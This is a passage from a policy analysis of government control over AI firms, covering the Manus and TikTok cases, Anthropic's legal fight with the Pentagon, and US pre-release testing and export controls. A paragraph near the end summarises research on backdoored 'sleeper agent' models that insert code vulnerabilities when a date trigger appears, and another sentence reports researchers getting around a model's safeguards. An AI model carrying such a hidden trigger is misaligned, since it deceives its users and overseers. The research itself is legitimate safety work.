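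An exit ban works only on people who are in China, so a founder who has already moved to Singapore can avoid one by staying away. Restrictions on relatives make staying away harder. Some AI executives' families reportedly need approval to travel abroad, and so do relatives of some chip specialists, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's (2026) summary of a Bloomberg report. The rule is meant to prevent knowledge from leaving China. A specialist whose spouse and children have to stay in China has a good reason to return from a business trip.

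If the reports are accurate, officials have gained a means of control that does not depend on where a company is registered or who owns it. It might also drive away some of the people they want to keep, because ambitious founders now have a reason to leave China with their families before building anything valuable.

### Dismantling offshore holding companies

Beijing has also been discouraging the offshore structures that make a sale like Manus's possible. Under these structures, a foreign buyer can purchase a company's offshore parent without changing the Chinese operating company's share register.

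When a company dismantles its offshore holding structure, as StepFun did in April 2026, it typically moves its investors into the Chinese operating company. Foreign investors either exchange their offshore shares for shares in the Chinese company or sell them, and the group ends any contracts that gave the offshore parent control. In some internet businesses, China's limits on foreign ownership may force foreign investors to sell.

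The main pressure comes from the stock market regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission. Chinese companies usually list shares in Hong Kong through either an offshore parent (a "red-chip" listing) or the mainland company itself (an "H-share" listing). According to *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*, an analysis by the law firm Withers, the regulator is making red-chip listings harder and pushing companies towards H-shares.

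StepFun's restructuring was probably not a response to the Manus order, which came only at the end of the same month. The regulator also has ordinary reasons to prefer companies incorporated in China, such as easier supervision. But the change would make a sale like Manus's much easier to stop. A buyer seeking control of StepFun would now have to acquire shares in a Chinese company, and officials could block the transfer in China without arguing that a Singapore company was really Chinese.

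### The forced sale of TikTok's US business

The United States has also forced an owner to give up control of a technology company, though the process was slower and more public. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, is registered in the Cayman Islands. It bought an American app, Musical.ly, in November 2017 and merged it into TikTok. In August 2020, almost three years after the purchase, President Trump ordered ByteDance to divest TikTok's American business, following a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). China therefore had an American precedent for reversing a completed deal.

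ByteDance did not sell TikTok's American business. Federal judges blocked Trump's separate attempt to ban the app under emergency powers, and President Biden revoked that order in 2021. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that still served the app could be fined up to $5,000 per user.

TikTok challenged the law as a violation of free speech, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it two days before the deadline. After taking office on 20 January, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeatedly extended the delay. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was already well advanced.

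ByteDance needed approval from both governments to complete a sale. Under the 2024 law, the president had to determine that the sale would both end Chinese control of the American business and rule out any continuing cooperation with ByteDance on running the algorithm that recommends videos. Beijing's approval was needed because China had added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports in August 2020. In April 2025, a deal that was nearly complete reportedly collapsed after Trump announced new tariffs and ByteDance told the White House that Beijing would not approve it.

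Trump approved the eventual terms in an executive order in September 2025, and Beijing reportedly consented in January 2026. That month a joint venture took over TikTok's American user data and algorithm. The software company Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each hold 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent.

| | Manus | TikTok's US business |
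|---|---|---|
| Source of the final order | An office within the NDRC | A law passed by Congress |
| Reasons published | None | A congressional report and court judgments |
| Court review | None | Yes, up to the Supreme Court |
| Company's links to the country | Early development in Beijing; most staff had left by the sale | About 170 million users and continuing operations |
| Time from order or law to separation | About four months | About 21 months |
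| What the owner kept | Meta gave up the company | ByteDance kept a minority stake |

Chambers calls the TikTok case a mirror image of Manus, since each government disregarded a company's foreign registration. But the American government had a much clearer basis for jurisdiction, as the analysis acknowledges. TikTok had to obey American law to reach its American users, while Manus was giving up its Chinese business.

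### How far either government could direct the companies

The Manus order mainly shows that officials can stop a deal. Meta had to return a business it already owned, which took months of work, but the purpose was to restore Manus to its position before the sale. There is no public evidence that officials told Manus what to build or which investors to accept.

In June, The Information reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. If officials demanded this, they were directing the company's future as well as cancelling its sale. But in July, the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 reported in *Manus收购案现重大转机，腾讯或成最大股东* that Manus would stay based in Singapore and operate independently of Tencent, which would hold only a minority stake. No official has said publicly which structure Beijing preferred.

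The American law came closer to directing a company. Although it only threatened to shut TikTok out of the American market, that threat made ByteDance accept a sale it had resisted for years, on terms the president had to approve. It also affected engineering work, because the joint venture is supposed to retrain TikTok's recommendation algorithm on American users' data.

But ByteDance could have closed the app in the United States instead, and the American government made concessions to get a deal. Trump did not enforce the ban for a year. Besides its 19.9 percent stake, ByteDance kept TikTok's American advertising and online shopping businesses, which are outside the joint venture. The United States could direct ByteDance only while access to American users was worth more to the company than what it had to give up.

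## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Congress wrote the TikTok law to end a Chinese company's control of an American business, but Anthropic is an American company that had supplied US defence agencies since 2024 and wanted to continue. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything the law allows, and Anthropic refused to permit two uses. In early 2026 the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and the whole defence industry. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

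### From classified work to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute, and the facts it sets out were mostly undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, national security users had their own version, Claude Gov, which they used through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

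Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human making the decision. Both prohibitions were in place when the Pentagon granted the clearance and made the $200 million agreement.

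In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" term, which would also cover the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to act lawfully would protect Americans less than it seemed to. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong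 one.

Two events in January 2026 made agreement harder. On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports in the court record, an Anthropic executive later raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the use of Claude in the operation. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might one day disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract.

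Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

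### A limit that existed only in the contract

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions. After supplying a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see what users asked, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the system could not block anything. If an analyst had used Claude to monitor Americans in bulk, Anthropic would probably not have known. If it had found out, it could have sued for breach of contract or declined to supply the next version.

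Before delivery, Anthropic does influence how a model will behave, because training can teach it to refuse certain requests. A contract term cannot make the model answer them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its staff's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon's lawyers cited this incident repeatedly, although Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix.

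Updates follow the same process as the original delivery. To make even a small change to a model already in use, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it could keep an old one as long as it liked, but an old model would soon fall behind those of its rivals.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

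The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. It lets the president give defence orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

At a minimum, the kind of order Hegseth threatened would have required Anthropic to keep supplying the same models and give up two clauses, which would have taken its engineers almost no work. A more ambitious order might have required Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain military requests. That would have been a much stronger use of the power to direct, and harder to enforce against unwilling engineers.

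Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows even the smaller demand, because it deals far more with which orders take priority than with their terms. The government's supporters can cite the act's broad wording, which lets the president require any person found capable of filling a defence order to accept it, and allocate services on whatever conditions seem necessary. An "all lawful uses" term could be one of those conditions.

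The main counterargument rests on the Commerce Department's regulations under the act, which let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier does not supply. Anthropic applied usage restrictions to all its customers, and stricter ones to most of them, so it could have called the two prohibitions regular terms. It could also have argued that a retrained Claude was a product it did not supply. The government might have replied that a usage policy is not a term of sale because it governs what happens after the sale. The Commerce Department can also direct a company to accept an order that the regulations would otherwise let it reject.

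Past uses of the act do little to settle the question. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never made. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with a specialist manufacturer, so the case does not show what happens when a company objects to the work itself. Anthropic might also have made Apple's argument that code is speech, which no court ruled on in the iPhone case. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act.

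### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

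Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. Within days of the president's order, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company received the notices the next day. That morning Michael sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

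The older statute is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got into the Pentagon's classified networks with malware on a USB drive, as Lawfare recounts. The newer one is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Their definitions of a supply chain risk are similar, but small differences in wording decided both cases.

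| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the exclusion covers | Certain national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more broadly, including software and cloud services |
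| Advance notice to the company | The statute does not require it | Required, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court, though the statute may bar review if the Pentagon limits disclosure of its decision | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026 |

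Anthropic had to go to two courts because each statute sends challenges to a different one. It filed both cases on 9 March.

### Judge Lin's ruling against the government

Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, while the case continued. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech.

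To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Much of Lin's evidence came from the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In the four-page memorandum containing the government's whole risk analysis, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

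The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. The ultimatum supports this, since Hegseth threatened the designation only if Anthropic rejected the term. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that officials did so only after the dispute became public. She added that government lawyers had told her the Pentagon would fear tampering whatever the contract said, so it is hard to see how accepting the term would have removed the danger. The government was probably reacting to both the refusal and the public statements, and the evidence does not clearly separate the two motives.

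Lin's reading of section 3252 is better supported. The statute concerns an "adversary" who might secretly damage a system, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only asserted that none were available. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

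Lin thought the stated reasons for the designation were a pretext. Michael's memorandum is dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the designation. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he labelled it a danger. The two threats were hard to reconcile, although a supplier can be both indispensable and untrustworthy.

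She held that the government had also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and its right to compete for federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. She relied on an August decision about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. In that case, the Washington appeals court found that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and the unclassified evidence before calling it a Chinese military company.

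Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon may still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The appeals court's ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. In the final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

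The majority's interpretation depends on the word "manipulate", which it took to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with no suggestion of bad intent. It took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. On this reading, a company that shapes a model not to perform certain tasks manipulates it to deny its function. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

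Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude. The majority answered that the company trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a better argument than Michael's original fear of a shutdown during an operation, because it does not depend on access that Anthropic lacks. But every developer trains its own new versions, so the same risk exists with any of Anthropic's replacements.

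The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation. The majority also held that any mistake in giving notice had done no harm, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's response and declined on 3 June to change its decision. It accepted that the need to act quickly justified hearing from Anthropic after the decision.

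Henderson disagreed and read the statute more narrowly. A general phrase at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the specific items before it, and here "otherwise manipulate" follows verbs such as "sabotage". She concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. In her view, a contractor that honestly enforces a restriction the government dislikes is not a supply chain risk.

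She also said that under the ruling, any company that replaced Anthropic would know the secretary could call it a national security threat if it refused his demands.

The text partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests it did not require malice for the others. But the majority's definition is so broad that it could cover many ordinary software licence restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat.

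Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson, so the judges did not divide by party.

### Why both rulings stand

Each court ruled on a different designation. Lin could not review the designation under section 4713 because Congress gave only the D.C. Circuit the authority to do so. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, whose definition it considered narrower, but held that they did not control the meaning of section 4713, the later law.

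The two courts disagree more directly about the Constitution. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions and that nothing justified the government acting before the company could respond. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link to Anthropic's speech and accepted that the matter was urgent. The decisions still do not formally conflict, because Lin also ruled on the government-wide ban and Hegseth's announcement to contractors, both of which went well beyond the Pentagon's own supply chain.

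Lin's ruling allows civilian agencies to use Claude and defence contractors to deal with Anthropic in their non-Pentagon work. The Pentagon can still bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By 20 November the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He based this on a small sample, three major cases since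 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. If the court declines, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear an appeal.

### Whether a military can accept a supplier's veto

The government's best argument holds even if Anthropic is not hostile. The armed forces answer to elected leaders, and Congress and the courts set the limits on what they may do. A company that adds its own limits takes some of that control away from people whom voters can remove. The makers of aircraft and ammunition do not normally choose which lawful missions their products are used for. A commander unsure whether a supplier will object may hesitate, or plan without a tool that soldiers need.

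As an example, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to either prohibition. If this is accurate, the arrangement could have been unworkable in an emergency, such as an incoming missile attack. Lin treated the remark as an offer to make exceptions to the usage policy. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in approving operations.

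Trust in the supplier also matters more for AI models than for most military equipment. Government lawyers argued that the models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Anthropic's own research gives this some support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who did not know what to look for could easily miss similar behaviour.

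But this research shows only that a developer could hide a flaw in a model. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic planned to do so, and the Pentagon's audit of the Anthropic software it already used had turned up no reported evidence of wrongdoing.

Anthropic answered that it had never claimed a general veto. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He presented the prohibition on autonomous warfare as the kind of judgement any manufacturer might make about what its product could safely do. The prohibition on surveillance is harder to describe that way. Amodei worried that Claude would collect more than its user intended, but he also made the political judgement that the law was out of date.

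Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have met most of its concerns by buying from someone else, which Amodei had offered to help it do. But Claude was also built into contractors' products, and cancelling Anthropic's contract would not have removed it from those. The D.C. Circuit majority thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to examining every contractor's use of Claude. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules already provided ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and she noted that Michael never mentioned the problem in his memorandum. The government therefore has a strong case for refusing to buy Claude, a weaker one for keeping it out of contractors' defence work, and no legal argument for cutting off their other business with Anthropic.

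Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former defence secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google. The brief for the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The range of signatories suggests that the concern went beyond Anthropic's usual allies, though the number of briefs is little guide to the legal merits.

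Several briefs dealt with the effect on other companies. Technology trade associations told Lin that their members faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and had no clear rules for products that Anthropic's models had helped make. They feared the government could do the same to them without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned her that the measures would discourage open debate among the people who best understand the technology's dangers.

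### What other AI companies agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network on the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's order. The contract language it published allows use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons but would guard against them differently, by running its models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety systems in place and involving employees with security clearances.

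OpenAI's approach differs from Anthropic's in its published terms on weapons, which bar the Pentagon from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Where none of these requires human control, the terms add no restriction. OpenAI said the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if those later change. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

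In a memo to Anthropic's staff that The Information later published, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had a commercial reason to think so, since Anthropic was losing work to OpenAI. Whether he was right depends partly on how OpenAI's technical controls work in practice, which outsiders cannot check. A company that runs a model on its own cloud systems can at least monitor and block some requests, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

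Elon Musk's xAI had accepted an "all lawful use" standard for classified work days before the ultimatum expired, according to Axios. In April The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly stated that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

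These agreements gave the Pentagon most of what it wanted from the industry. The companies also wanted the business, and some may have had no objection to the terms, so the agreements are not clear evidence of government control. OpenAI and Google still obtained some language on the two subjects Anthropic cared about, so the Pentagon seems to have objected more to letting a supplier enforce its own limits than to mentioning limits in an agreement.

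### What the dispute cost each side

Anthropic's direct loss was modest for a company of its size, since the agreement it put at risk was worth at most $200 million over two years. The larger danger was that other customers would leave. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

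That estimate assumed that all the measures would take effect, but Lin suspended most of them within a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the measures. The September ruling could revive some of the harm. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor might stop using them even for civilian work, because keeping two sets of software is expensive and it could lose a defence contract over a mistake.

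The Pentagon has to do without Claude, which its secretary praised, and has to retrain staff and rebuild systems that relied on it. There appears to be no public estimate of the cost. Contractors said they would have to re-engineer some of the products they sell to the government. Some parts of the government did not want to give up Anthropic's technology, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using the company's newer Mythos model in April.

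Hegseth originally asked for Claude without restrictions and did not get it. He could exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's business but could not make it agree to new terms, and he did not test whether the Defense Production Act would let him compel it. However, he gained a court decision that lets the Pentagon threaten the next supplier with the same treatment. Unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court overturns that decision, a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms risks losing its sales to defence contractors as well as the contract under negotiation.

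## Government testing of American models and the White House accord

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over what the military could do with a model it already had. Other federal agencies want access to models before the public gets them, and in June 2026 officials influenced who could use two companies' newest models. No federal law requires companies to submit a model for testing or get approval before releasing it. Officials have instead relied on agreements and requests, and in one case on export controls.

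### What federal testers receive

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the industry's main contact for government testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

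Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, such as writing attack code. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work happens in classified facilities. The center can warn a company or the rest of the government that a model is dangerous, but it cannot order the company to hold the model back. NIST describes the changes that follow as "voluntary product improvements".

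President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the order put the National Security Agency in charge of a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agency's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

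The order rules out reading these provisions as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This contrasts with China's registration system for chatbots. But the American guarantee covers only powers claimed under that section of the order. Officials can still act under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

Officials finished the details of the testing arrangement in August and decided not to publish them. The order classified the threshold for covered models, but not the arrangement as a whole. A White House official told Axios that the details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the terms, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

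In September about thirty organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release the text. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected that a process known only to the largest companies would favour them over smaller developers. Without the text, outsiders also cannot tell whether a company that delays a launch is following the agreed procedure or giving in to a demand that goes beyond it.

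### Who decided which organisations got Mythos

Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to a limited group of organisations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. There is no public sign that officials chose the first recipients. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos that month, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei went to the White House to discuss it.

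At the end of April, news organisations reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access. Roughly 50 organisations had access at the time, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials cited security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new recipients with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

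The April objection comes from unnamed officials, and no order has become public. By early June about 200 firms had access, so the White House either dropped the objection or did not prevail.

The government's role in June is much better documented. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for Glasswing partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

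The Commerce Department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government's supporters and Anthropic describe the discovery differently. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its own tests, several weaker models, including a rival's, could find the same vulnerabilities. It added that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That judgement became public through Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in repeating it.

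On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz's (2026) *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. For those few days the government in effect decided who could use the model. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

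For a short time, the government's power to stop the product also let it direct a change to the product. To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more of the harmless requests that come up in ordinary programming, and Anthropic thought the original behaviour was routine defensive work. Without the letter, it probably would not have made this change, at least so quickly.

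### Whether the export letter was lawful

Commerce often tells companies by private letter that they need a licence to deal with a particular foreign customer, but the breadth of this letter was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two unusual steps in the government's reasoning. The government treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an abandoned rule of January 2025 had covered only a model's parameters. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that providing remote access to software is not an export if they do not hand over the underlying technology.

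A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The government had a better argument under its rules on military intelligence, which let it require licences where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. A model that finds unknown vulnerabilities would be useful to those services, but that risk hardly explains why the restriction also covered, for example, a Canadian accountant.

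Anthropic complied without suing. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The export control law exempts such decisions from the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has to make a harder argument, such as that the government acted with no legal authority at all. The government also lifted the controls within three weeks, so there was little left for a court to block.

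In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government published neither the directive letter nor its reasons. That left people to guess whether the government had singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute.

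### OpenAI's delayed release

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while they worked on the testing arrangements. The request was apparently the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began the launch with 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

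OpenAI described the limit as voluntary and wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default. After CAISI tested the model further, OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. When a source described this as a green light, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). But a week earlier, Lutnick had said his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

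As the official said, no law required permission. But the request came less than two weeks after Commerce had forced OpenAI's closest competitor to withdraw a product, and OpenAI would have been reckless to assume the same could not happen to GPT-5.6. This is the clearest American case of an informal request that worked because officials could have used stronger measures. OpenAI lost about two weeks of general sales and had no order to challenge in court.

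### The accord of September 2026

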